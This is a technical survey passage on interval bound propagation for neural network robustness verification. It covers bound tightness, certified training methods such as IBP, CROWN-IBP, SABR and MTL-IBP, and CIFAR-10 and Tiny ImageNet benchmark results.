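The two paths from the first input to the first output contribute 1 and 6, and those from the second input contribute $-1$ and $-3$. For each input, the paths to the second output also agree in sign. Multiplying the matrices of absolute values therefore gives entries of 7, 4, 5 and 3, the same magnitudes as in the true product.

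Reversing the signs of the second input and the second output turns this example into a non-negative network, with every weight positive. Something similar holds for every exact two-layer network without zero weights. Let $p_{ij}$ be the common sign of all paths from input $j$ to output $i$. The path through the first hidden node has this sign, so $p_{ij} = r_it_j$, where $r_i$ is the sign of $(W_2)_{i1}$ and $t_j$ is the sign of $(W_1)_{1j}$. With $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, the $2d$ signs $r_i$ and $t_j$ determine all $d^2$ signs of the product matrix. Reversing all $2d$ signs at once leaves the product matrix's signs unchanged, so there are only $2d - 1$ free choices. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs are free. Mao and colleagues get the same count by fixing one row and one column, which determines every other sign.

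This severely restricts a classifier, because any two outputs must either respond in the same direction to every input or respond in opposite directions to every input. If brightening one pixel raises the logits for both "1" and "7", then no pixel can raise one of them and lower the other. When the last layer is merged with the subtraction, the same restriction applies to the margins instead of the logits.

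An equivalent test takes any two rows and two columns of $W_2W_1$ and multiplies the four entries where they meet. If the product is negative, the network can't be exact, provided that none of the weights involved is zero. On their poster, Mao and colleagues apply this test without the proviso to the product matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries multiply to $-24$, so according to the poster, the network is not propagation invariant. But if $W_1$ is the identity matrix and $W_2$ is the matrix above, each input reaches each output along only one nonzero path, and IBP is exact. The revised paper includes the missing assumption. Zero weights therefore make the sign condition less restrictive, because they remove paths that could otherwise conflict.

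### Tightness of random weights

Before training, the weights are usually independent random numbers with mean zero, so path products have random signs and many of them cancel. Suppose both layers have Gaussian weights, scaled to variance 1, and there are $d$ hidden nodes. A path product is the product of two independent standard Gaussians, whose absolute value averages $2/\pi$. IBP adds these absolute values over $d$ paths, which gives $2d/\pi$ on average.

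For the optimal box we need the average absolute value of the sum itself. Given the weights of the first layer, the sum is Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of $d$ squared weights, which is close to $d$. Its absolute value therefore averages about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$. Dividing the two averages gives

$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\right)}{d\;\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac d2\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}}.$$

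The exact formula on the left, in which $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, comes from Mao and colleagues. It compares average radii, which is not quite the same as the average tightness. Its value is 1 for one hidden node, 0.79 for two, 0.39 for ten and 0.056 for 500.

Merging the last layer doesn't help here, because the difference between two rows of independent Gaussian weights is another such row. With 500 hidden nodes and two classes, IBP can therefore certify only about 6% of the safe radius. Changing the scale of the initial weights leaves the tightness unchanged. Mao and colleagues make this point about an initialization designed to keep the size of the IBP box constant from layer to layer.

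Tightness falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove that a linear network of $L$ Gaussian layers has tightness at most $\tau(d)^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$, where $d$ is the smallest hidden width. For seven layers of width 500, this gives about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The proof groups the layers in pairs and counts only the cancellation inside each pair, so it leaves out much of the looseness.

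Counting whole paths gives a sharper bound. If every layer has width $d$, there are $d^{L-1}$ paths between an input and an output. The absolute value of each path product averages $(2/\pi)^{L/2}$, and IBP adds all of them. The path products are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so their true sum has a standard deviation of only $d^{(L-1)/2}$. The average absolute value of a variable with mean zero is at most its standard deviation, so

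$$\tau \;\le\; \left(\frac{\pi}{2}\right)^{L/2} d^{-(L-1)/2}.$$

For seven layers of width 500 this is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$.

Krukowski and colleagues found the same kind of decay for random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without changing distances. Each row of such a matrix is a random unit vector with $n$ entries, typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, so the absolute values in a row add up to about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. IBP multiplies the radius by this factor at every layer. But a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the optimal box grows by this factor only once, however many layers there are. With $n = 500$ and five layers, the optimal box is about 18 times as wide as the input box, while the IBP box is about 1.8 million times as wide.

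The layers have to be random for this result to hold, since the identity matrix is also orthogonal and doesn't enlarge a box at all. Krukowski and colleagues conclude that IBP is a poor way to check already trained networks. That goes beyond the theorem, because training changes the weights, and training on interval bounds can raise tightness above 0.9. The theorem still gives a reason to expect loose bounds for networks trained only for accuracy, because nothing in their training discourages cancellation.

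### What happens in a narrow layer

So far, wider layers have meant less tightness, but a layer can also be too narrow. Images vary in fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so passing them through a small number of nodes might seem to lose nothing. Mao and colleagues studied a linear version in which all data lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space. A network with $k$ hidden nodes can then compress each data point to $k$ numbers and rebuild it perfectly. Its first matrix is $U_k^\top$ and its second is $U_k$, where the columns of $U_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

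Although the network reproduces every data point, it doesn't reproduce a box around one. For a random subspace, the average IBP radius after rebuilding is

$$\left(\frac1d + \frac{2(d-1)}{\pi d}\right)k\,\varepsilon,$$

which is about $0.64\,k\varepsilon$ when $d$ is large. The optimal radius grows more slowly, like $\sqrt{2k/\pi}\,\varepsilon$ for large $k$ and much larger $d$. With $k = 20$ and a very large $d$, the IBP box is 12.7 times as wide as the input box and the optimal box 3.5 times as wide. The ratio approaches $\sqrt{\pi/(2k)}$, the same tightness as for a random hidden layer of width $k$.

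The optimal box grows because of the network itself, so a better bounding method cannot remove the growth. Each rebuilt coordinate mixes all $d$ input coordinates, which can all move in the worst direction at once within an input box. Most inputs in the box lie outside the subspace, but the certificate has to cover them.

If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, $k = d$, the second layer exactly undoes the first. The network then returns its input, and the optimal box is the input box. The IBP box still depends on which rotation the first layer uses. It is exact if the first layer is the identity, but for a random rotation of 500 coordinates it is on average about 319 times as wide as the optimal box. Only a hidden layer that is wide enough can keep the coordinates separate.

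In simulations with synthetic data, Mao and colleagues found the predicted growth, which was linear for IBP and slower than linear for the optimal box. They use reconstruction as a stand-in for classification, but a classifier doesn't need to preserve every detail of an image. The theorem is therefore better evidence for a mechanism than for any particular width.

### Tightness with ReLU

The sign condition is still sufficient when a network contains ReLU or other increasing activation functions. Suppose that, for each input-output pair, all paths share a sign. If each input coordinate is set to the end of its interval that raises a given output, every hidden node feeding that output is at exactly the bound IBP uses for it, because increasing functions never reverse the direction of a change. The output therefore reaches its upper bound. It reaches its lower bound at the opposite corner of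 the input box, so IBP is exact at every radius. The condition is no longer necessary, however. For example, a path with the wrong sign does not loosen the bounds if it passes through a node that is off throughout the box.

For networks that don't satisfy the condition, the tightness depends on the input and the radius, and computing the optimal box becomes intractable. Mao and colleagues therefore define a local tightness, which compares how fast the two boxes grow when the radius increases from zero. In a sufficiently small box no node switches between on and off, so the network is linear there. Let $D_k$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each node of layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for each node that is off, and let $W_L$ be the output layer. The local tightness of output $i$ is

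$$\tau_i = \frac{\bigl(|W_LD_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1|\,\mathbf 1\bigr)_i}{\bigl(|W_L|D_{L-1}|W_{L-1}|\cdots D_1|W_1|\,\mathbf 1\bigr)_i}.$$

This is the earlier ratio for linear networks, restricted to paths whose nodes are all on. At random initialization about half the nodes are on, so about half as many path products can cancel. For one wide hidden layer, Mao and colleagues prove that tightness is larger than in the linear case by a factor that approaches $\sqrt 2$. That raises the value at width 500 from 0.056 to about 0.08. In simulations on MNIST, the factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, which the proof doesn't cover.

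The local measure can't detect looseness that appears only when nodes switch on or off. The toy margin $1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ has one active node near $u = 0.5$, so its local tightness is 1. At radius 1, the input ranges from $-0.5$ to 1.5 and the margin from 0 to 1.5. IBP gives margin bounds of $-0.5$ and 1.5, so the actual tightness is 0.75.

Mao and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by computing the exact tightness of small convolutional networks with mixed-integer linear programming, which represents whether each ReLU is on or off with a 0-or-1 variable. For two MNIST networks trained at radius 0.05, one with PGD attacks and one with IBP, the local measure was off by at most 0.5% up to the training radius and by 2.2% at radius 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was off by less than 0.3% for a network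 trained with PGD and was about 1.2% too high for one trained with IBP.

These errors are small because few nodes switch. Mao and colleagues report that about 1% of nodes switch in the networks and at the radii typically used in this research. Most of those networks were trained for robustness, and exact computation is feasible only for small networks, so the local measure may be less accurate for large networks with ordinary training.

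### Dominance limits the size of the box

Weighted diagonal dominance guarantees that the embedded network has a unique fixed point and that its box encloses the true hidden states. Davydov and colleagues distinguish such an enclosure from the tightest possible one, and their theorem promises only the former. A linear implicit network shows how far apart the two can be. With the identity as its activation function, the hidden state is $z_u = (I - A)^{-1}(Bu + b)$, so the optimal radius is

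$$r^{\text{opt}} = |(I - A)^{-1}B|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1.$$

To find the embedded radius, subtract the equation for the lower bounds from the one for the upper bounds and halve the result. This gives $r = Mr + |B|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1$, where $M$ has the diagonal of $A$ and the absolute values of its other entries. Therefore

$$r^{\text{emb}} = (I - M)^{-1}|B|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1.$$

Under dominance, $I - M$ is the comparison matrix of $I - A$. It keeps the positive diagonal of $I - A$ and replaces every other entry with minus its absolute value.

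Dominance makes the embedded radius finite, and the earlier sensitivity bound keeps it below a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon/(1 - \mu_+)$. This limits the width of the box, but tightness also depends on how wide the smallest valid box is.

To compare the two radii, solve the self-connections first. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $1 - A_{ii}$, and let $K$ contain the remaining connections $A_{ij}/(1 - A_{ii})$, with zeros on its diagonal. Then $I - A = D(I - K)$, and under dominance both inverses can be written as infinite sums:

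$$(I - A)^{-1}B = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}K^nD^{-1}B, \qquad (I - M)^{-1}|B| = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}|K|^nD^{-1}|B|.$$

The term for $n$ collects all routes from an input to a node that use $n$ connections between nodes. A route may pass through the same node several times, unlike a path in a feedforward network. Routes of opposite sign can cancel in the first sum, while the second adds their absolute values. So the embedded box is exact if and only if, for each input and each node, all routes from that input to that node have the same sign. For output bounds, the routes extend through $C$. In a feedforward network, this is the sign condition of Mao and colleagues.

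Loops make the condition harder to meet. If the weights around a loop of two or more nodes multiply to a negative number, a route changes sign each time it goes around the loop. Any such loop that an input can reach therefore makes the embedded box too wide. A negative self-connection does not have this effect, because $D$ accounts for it exactly.

Two small networks with the same matrix measure can thus have very different tightness. Let $B = I$ and, for $0 < a < 1$,

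$$A_{\text{same}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a \\ a & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{opposite}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a \\ -a & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With equal weights $\eta$, $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{opposite}}$ both have measure $a$ and give an embedded radius of $\varepsilon/(1 - a)$ for each node. This radius is exact for $A_{\text{same}}$. For $A_{\text{opposite}}$, the optimal radius is $\varepsilon(1 + a)/(1 + a^2)$, so the tightness is $(1 - a^2)/(1 + a^2)$.

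| $a$ | Embedded radius, both networks | Optimal radius, same signs | Optimal radius, opposite signs | Tightness, opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | $1.2\varepsilon$ | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | $10\varepsilon$ | $10\varepsilon$ | $1.05\varepsilon$ | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | $100\varepsilon$ | $100\varepsilon$ | $1.005\varepsilon$ | 0.01 |

In the last row, the hidden state of the network with opposite signs changes barely more than the input does, but its box is 100 times as wide as the input box.

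Dominance does guarantee some tightness in one case, where every node has its own independent input ($B = I$), no node has a self-connection, and every row of $|A|$ sums to at most $\mu < 1$. The embedded radius is then at most $\varepsilon/(1 - \mu)$. Each row $x$ of $(I - A)^{-1}$ satisfies $x - xA = e_i$, where $e_i$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The absolute values of the entries of $x - xA$ sum to 1, and this sum is at most $1 + \mu$ times the same sum for $x$, so the optimal radius is at least $\varepsilon/(1 + \mu)$. The tightness is therefore at least $(1 - \mu)/(1 + \mu)$, which is one third for $\mu = 0.5$.

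When nodes share inputs, this guarantee no longer holds. Let two hidden nodes both equal $u$, and let the output be their difference. The output is always zero, but IBP gives it a radius of $2\varepsilon$, so the bound's tightness is 0. The network satisfies dominance because it is feedforward. We can choose the weights $\eta$ to bring its matrix measure as close to zero as we like without changing the network or its box, so a small measure does not imply a tight box.

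The same formulas apply to a ReLU network wherever all its nodes stay on. In the two-node example of Jafarpour and colleagues, the tightness is 0.59 for the first output and 0.79 for the second. One node excites the other and is inhibited by it, so the product of the weights around the loop is negative. Changing the inhibitory weight from $-\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac14$ would make the embedded box exact without changing the matrix measure or either embedded radius.

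If some nodes are off, setting their rows of $A$, $M$, $B$ and $|B|$ to zero gives the local version for small boxes.

Bounding the hidden state in other coordinates can recover lost tightness. In 2021, Jafarpour and colleagues listed such state transformations as future work. In the small feedforward network, bounding $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead of $u_1 + u_2$ and $u_1 - u_2$ would make the logit bounds exact while both nodes are on. In general this is harder, because ReLU acts on the original coordinates, and a box in new coordinates must also account for nodes that switch on or off.

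## Training networks so that interval bounds work

Interval bounds are usually loose on a network trained only for accuracy. Certified training can tighten them by including the IBP margin bounds in the loss, so that gradient descent improves the bounds along with the accuracy.

### Turning margin bounds into a loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. If the correct class $t$ has margin $m_j$ against each other class $j$, this loss is

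$$\ell(m) = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne t} e^{-m_j}\Bigr),$$

which falls as any margin grows. IBP supplies a lower bound $L_j$ on each margin over the whole input box. Putting these bounds in place of the margins gives the IBP loss, which is at least as large as the loss at any input in the box:

$$\ell(L) \;\ge\; \max_{\|v-u\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(m(v)).$$

The right-hand side is the worst-case loss. Computing it exactly is intractable, so certified training minimizes the upper bound on the left. If the IBP loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, every term $e^{-L_j}$ is below 1, so every $L_j$ is positive and IBP certifies the answer.

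In the small network with two logits, the margin at $u = (1, 0.5)$ is 1 and the ordinary loss is 0.31. At radius 0.1 the merged test gives a margin bound of 0.6, so the IBP loss is 0.44. At radius 0.25 the bound is 0 and the IBP loss is $\ln 2$.

Gowal and colleagues describe the loss in terms of worst-case logits, which combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bound for every other class. Merging the last layer replaces the differences between these logits with the tighter bounds $L_j$. The whole calculation consists of additions, multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, so ordinary training software can compute its gradient.

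Training on this loss alone from the start tends to fail, because the bounds of a random network are extremely loose. Gowal and colleagues therefore minimize a mixture,

$$\kappa\,\ell(m(u)) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell(L).$$

They start with $\kappa = 1$, which is ordinary training, and slowly lower it to ½ while raising the perturbation radius from 0 to its target. Training did not work properly without the gradual increase in the radius. In their experience, networks generalize better when the target is larger than the radius used for testing.

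Training with IBP is fast. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. A pass took 8.5 seconds when training on PGD attacks and two minutes with an earlier certified method based on linear bounds.

After training, IBP certified almost as many CIFAR-10 test images as an exact solver at radius 8/255, 31.6% against 32.0%. At 2/255 the gap was larger, 44.1% against 50.0%. Clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) fell sharply on harder data. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, an IBP-trained network classified 16% of the images correctly, compared with 51% after ordinary training, and IBP certified 6%.

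### Stabilizing the start of training

Raising the radius gradually lengthens training. One earlier version of certified training on CIFAR-10 took 2,000 passes through the data and needed the first 900 to reach the full radius. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced much of the difficulty to the initial weights.

Their analysis follows the average width of an interval from one layer to the next. In a layer with $n$ inputs and random weights, the affine step multiplies the average width by $n$ times the average absolute weight. With weights symmetric around zero, a ReLU then halves it. To see why, compare an interval $[a, b]$ with its mirror image $[-b, -a]$, which is equally likely. After the ReLU their widths add up to $b - a$, so on average each keeps half. The width therefore grows by the factor

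$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb E|W|$$

per layer. For a common initialization method this equals $\sqrt n/4$, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$ instead, which makes the factor exactly 1. This keeps the box from growing but leaves its tightness unchanged.

Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training switches off too many nodes. A node that is off throughout the box has an output interval of width zero, so switching nodes off easily lowers the IBP loss, but those nodes contribute nothing to classification. They reduced the problem with batch normalization, which recentres each node's input around zero before the ReLU. They also added a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that penalizes growing intervals and an imbalance between on and off nodes. The regularizer matters most early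 in training and fades out as the radius reaches its target.

With these changes, a network trained for 160 passes through CIFAR-10 reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% at radius 8/255. This was higher than the earlier results and took between a twentieth and a sixtieth of the training computation for the same architecture.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, had tackled the same instability with better bounds. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP for the hidden layers but bounds the final margins with CROWN. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries linear expressions from the output back to the input, so some shared terms can cancel. Using it only for the margins keeps it affordable when there are few classes. With $L^{\text{lin}}$ for these margin bounds, the robust part of the loss is

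$$\ell\bigl((1-\beta)\,L + \beta\,L^{\text{lin}}\bigr).$$

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss computed from it is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the usual schedule, $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0, so training relies on the tighter bounds early and ends with plain IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues reached 54.0% certified accuracy, compared with 44.1% for IBP.

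### Losses below the worst case

For a network with loose bounds, the IBP loss can be far above the worst-case loss. Training on it then reduces accuracy by penalizing errors that no input in the box can cause. The loss in PGD training is computed at an actual input in the box, so it is never above the worst-case loss and may be well below it. The more recent methods aim for a loss between the PGD and IBP losses.

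SABR, introduced by Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) in *Certified Training*, applies IBP to a small box inside the full box of radius $\varepsilon$. An attack first searches for a bad input within radius $(1-\lambda)\varepsilon$ of the original. IBP then bounds the margins over a box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$ around that input. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives IBP training, and $\lambda = 0$ gives PGD training.

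For the toy margin $1.5 - |u|$ at $u = 0$ with $\varepsilon = 1$, the smallest margin is 0.5, but the IBP bound is $-0.5$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, if the attack finds $u = 0.8$, the small box is $[0.6, 1]$. One of the two hidden nodes is off on this box, so the IBP bound is 0.5, the exact minimum for the full box. If the attack fails and stays at 0, the small box is $[-0.2, 0.2]$ and the bound is 1.1, which is too high for the full box.

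*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) attributes SABR's better accuracy to this reduction in accumulated error, even though the loss is not a sound estimate of robustness.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, get a similar effect by averaging. Their MTL-IBP loss is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(m(v_{\text{adv}})) + \gamma\,\ell(L),$$

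where $v_{\text{adv}}$ is the input found by an attack and $\gamma$ is the weight of the IBP loss. A variant called CC-IBP averages the margins before applying the loss. Because cross-entropy is convex, its value is never above that of MTL-IBP for the same $\gamma$.

| Training loss at the full radius | Guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss? |
|---|---|
| PGD training | no, it is never above the worst case |
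| IBP alone, $\kappa = 0$ | yes |
| IBP mixed with the ordinary loss, $\kappa > 0$ | no |
| CROWN-IBP, $\kappa = 0$ | yes |
| SABR, $\lambda < 1$ | no |
| MTL-IBP, $\gamma < 1$ | no |

The mixture that Gowal and colleagues used therefore already lacked the guarantee, although its IBP term has it.

The training method doesn't affect whether the final certificate is valid. After training, a sound verifier takes the fixed weights and bounds the margins over the full box around each test input, and its proof holds for any weights. A poor training loss can still produce a network for which few proofs succeed.

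Kaulen and colleagues report that, for the original MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, CROWN certified 51.4% of the test images and a complete verifier certified 63.2%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%. So at the smaller radius, a large part of the network's score depended on much heavier verification.

### Why the loosest bounds train best

Tighter bounding methods certify more answers on an ordinary network, but in practice they usually give a worse training loss. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same networks with five bounding methods and certified each with the method used to train it. All except IBP carry linear expressions back through the network. DeepZ encloses an uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines, CROWN chooses the lower line according to the interval, and hBox uses constant bounds for uncertain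 ReLUs but keeps exact expressions for the others. The fifth method is CROWN-IBP with the linear margin bounds throughout training.

| Bounding method | Strength on an ordinary digit network | Certified after training, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified after training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bounds only | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
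| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The strength in the second column is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, measured on one network trained only for accuracy.

The hBox bounds are provably never looser than IBP's, so on any given network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. With a perfect optimizer, training with hBox would therefore do at least as well as training with IBP. The worse results must come from gradient descent finding worse weights when training with hBox, not from the tightness of the bounds itself.

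Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles. The first is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Take the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(u + w) + 1$, where the input $u$ and the trainable parameter $w$ both lie between $-1$ and 1. For every such $w$, the true minimum over $u$ is 1, and IBP gives exactly this bound. CROWN also gets the bound 1 when $w \le 0$, because it uses the lower line 0 for the ReLU. For $w > 0$ it switches to the line $u + w$ and gets the bound $w$, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as $w$ rises past zero. A gradient computed on one side of the jump contains no information about the other side.

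The second obstacle, which they call sensitivity, is the complexity of the formula for the bounds. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP bounds change piecewise linearly. DeepZ and CROWN, however, divide by interval widths at each uncertain ReLU, and these fractions multiply from layer to layer. With two hidden layers of 100 nodes, their bounds can be ratios of polynomials of degree up to 60,000, and such functions may have many poor local optima.

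Every alternative in the table has at least one of these defects, so the comparison can't show how much each defect matters. A further experiment isolates the effect of the jumps. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount on both sides. Certified accuracy on MNIST fell to 80.0% when they widened by 1 and to 13.4% when they widened by 5, so looseness hurts when everything else stays the same. They then replaced the fixed amount with smaller amounts that jump as the weights change, which makes the bounds tighter. The network reached 81.8% with few jumps but only 57.0% with very frequent jumps.

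Zhang and colleagues had offered a different explanation, that linear bounds restrict the weights too strongly. When they trained a digit network with linear bounds, the norm of one layer's weights stopped growing, and at large radii it shrank slightly. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing. The two explanations are compatible, since poor optimization could also leave a network with small weights.

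Training also changes which bounds are tight. Zhang and colleagues took a digit classifier trained with IBP at radius 0.3 and certified it by several methods. IBP certified 89% of the images, CROWN 35%, and an older linear method 2%. The way each method bounds a ReLU helps explain this. For an input interval $[-1, 2]$, CROWN's lower line allows an output of $-1$, while IBP gives the correct minimum of 0. A network trained with IBP can rely on that bound of 0, which linear methods fail to preserve. The paradox therefore arises partly because methods are called tight based on how they perform on ordinary networks.

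The pattern has exceptions. On one fully connected network that classifies pictures of clothing, CROWN-IBP with linear bounds narrowly beat IBP, 41.1% to 40.4%. CROWN-IBP can also do better than IBP when it switches to plain IBP during training.

### What training does to the weights

Two networks can compute the same function and have very different interval bounds. Suppose one input reaches one output through two linear hidden nodes, with path strengths 3 and $-2$. The output is $3u - 2u = u$, but its IBP radius is $5\varepsilon$. With strengths 1 and 0, the output is still $u$, but the radius is $\varepsilon$. Both networks have the same ordinary loss, but the IBP loss is lower for the second. IBP training therefore removes cancelling paths even when this doesn't change the output. When good classification needs cancellation, IBP training lowers accuracy.

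Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks. They show that the difference between the gradients of the IBP loss and the ordinary loss never acts to reduce tightness. The theorem assumes that all outputs have the same tightness with respect to every input, and that the optimal box's response to changes in the weights is limited relative to the IBP box's response.

They also measured local tightness in a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with five different methods. COLT combines adversarial training with certified training but doesn't use IBP bounds, and IBP-R uses IBP bounds only as a regularizer with a very small weight. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

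| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Clean | Certified | Tightness at 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

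At radius 2/255, the IBP box of the PGD-trained network is about 1,000 times as wide as the optimal box. IBP training reduces this ratio to 1.25, but clean accuracy falls from 81.2% to 63.0%. At both radii, clean accuracy falls steadily as the IBP box gets closer in width to the optimal box.

A network doesn't need tight interval bounds to achieve high certified accuracy, by contrast, because a complete verifier produced these scores. At 2/255 the network with the best result has a tightness of only 0.033, while at 8/255 the best network has a tightness of 0.95. A complete verifier can apparently make up for loose interval bounds when the box is small, but much less when it is large.

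In SABR, tightness depends mainly on $\lambda\varepsilon$, the size of the small box that IBP propagates, and hardly on the radius $\varepsilon$. Mao and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 1 at radius 2/255 on a larger network. Clean and certified accuracy both rose until $\lambda$ reached 0.4, where tightness dropped below 0.5. At smaller $\lambda$, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy stopped.

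### Width and depth

With random weights, tightness falls much faster with depth than with width. Training has to undo this loss, so added depth should make training harder than added width does. Mao and colleagues tested this by training networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. To gauge how well each network could fit the task, they measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share rose up to seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network can in principle represent more. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose. Apparently, keeping the bounds tight constrained the deeper networks so much that they fitted the data less well.

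Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width kept raising the certified share, though by less at each step, and gradually reduced tightness. This fits the theory that a narrow layer forces a box to grow even when the layer preserves the data.

On test images the gains are small. Doubling the width at radius 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.9% to 56.2% for IBP, from 62.8% to 63.3% for SABR and from 60.9% to 62.0% for IBP-R. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, IBP went from 19.5% to 19.9% at radius 1/255. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.2% to 34.0%, although Mao and colleagues write that width helped in every setting.

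The comparison by Kaulen and colleagues supports wide networks less strongly. Wide seven-layer networks achieved very good combinations of clean and certified accuracy, but for SABR more than half of the best combinations came from networks of the usual width. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Each training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of scores is not enough to judge a method. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network is at least as good on both scores and better on one. For each method and test, they automatically searched 300 combinations of settings. All networks had the same seven-layer architecture, and a complete verifier produced the final scores. Each cell below gives the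 clean accuracy, then the certified accuracy, of the network with the highest certified accuracy among those they list in detail.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 79.90 / 64.49 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

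SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly ahead at the small radii. SABR also does best when clean accuracy matters most. One SABR network at radius 2/255 reaches 81.96% clean accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy, a gain of two points in clean accuracy and a loss of less than half a point in certified accuracy.

At 8/255, the four methods differ by less than one point of certified accuracy. Scores for the same configuration had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points across random seeds, so the order of the methods means little. The older methods do better when clean accuracy matters more. For example, one IBP network reaches 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy, while the SABR network with the highest clean accuracy reaches 59.12% and 28.68%. Gowal and colleagues reached 32.0% certified accuracy at this radius in 2018 with a different network, so the gain over the past eight years is less than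 four points.

Much of the apparent progress between methods came from uneven tuning. The original SABR network for Tiny ImageNet had 28.85% clean accuracy and 20.46% certified accuracy, and the new search raised these by about 12 and 8 points, respectively. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 rose seven points above its originally published result. Keeping some weight on the ordinary loss was important for IBP and CROWN-IBP, although later studies had dropped it.

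The settings found by the search agree with the tightness measurements. For the MTL-IBP networks in the table, the weight on the IBP loss is 0.002 at 2/255 and 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet, but 0.488 at 8/255. The radius of SABR's small box is 2.9% of the full radius at 2/255 and 50% at 8/255. The search allowed values from 0.001 to 0.5 for both settings. Some of the chosen values are at or near these limits, so a wider search might find better ones.

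All of these scores are probably too high as estimates for new images, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on the same test images that they used for scoring, as is usual in this field. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. At 2/255 every resulting front was worse than the one tuned on the test images, and at 8/255 almost every one was. Part of the difference may come from training on fewer images.

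Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) change the adversarial half of the loss in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first train a teacher network on PGD attacks, then train a student network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones. An IBP loss keeps the student's bounds tight. Ordinary adversarial training rewards larger margins without limit, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class 90% and a rival 5%, the target margin is $\ln 18 \approx 2.9$.

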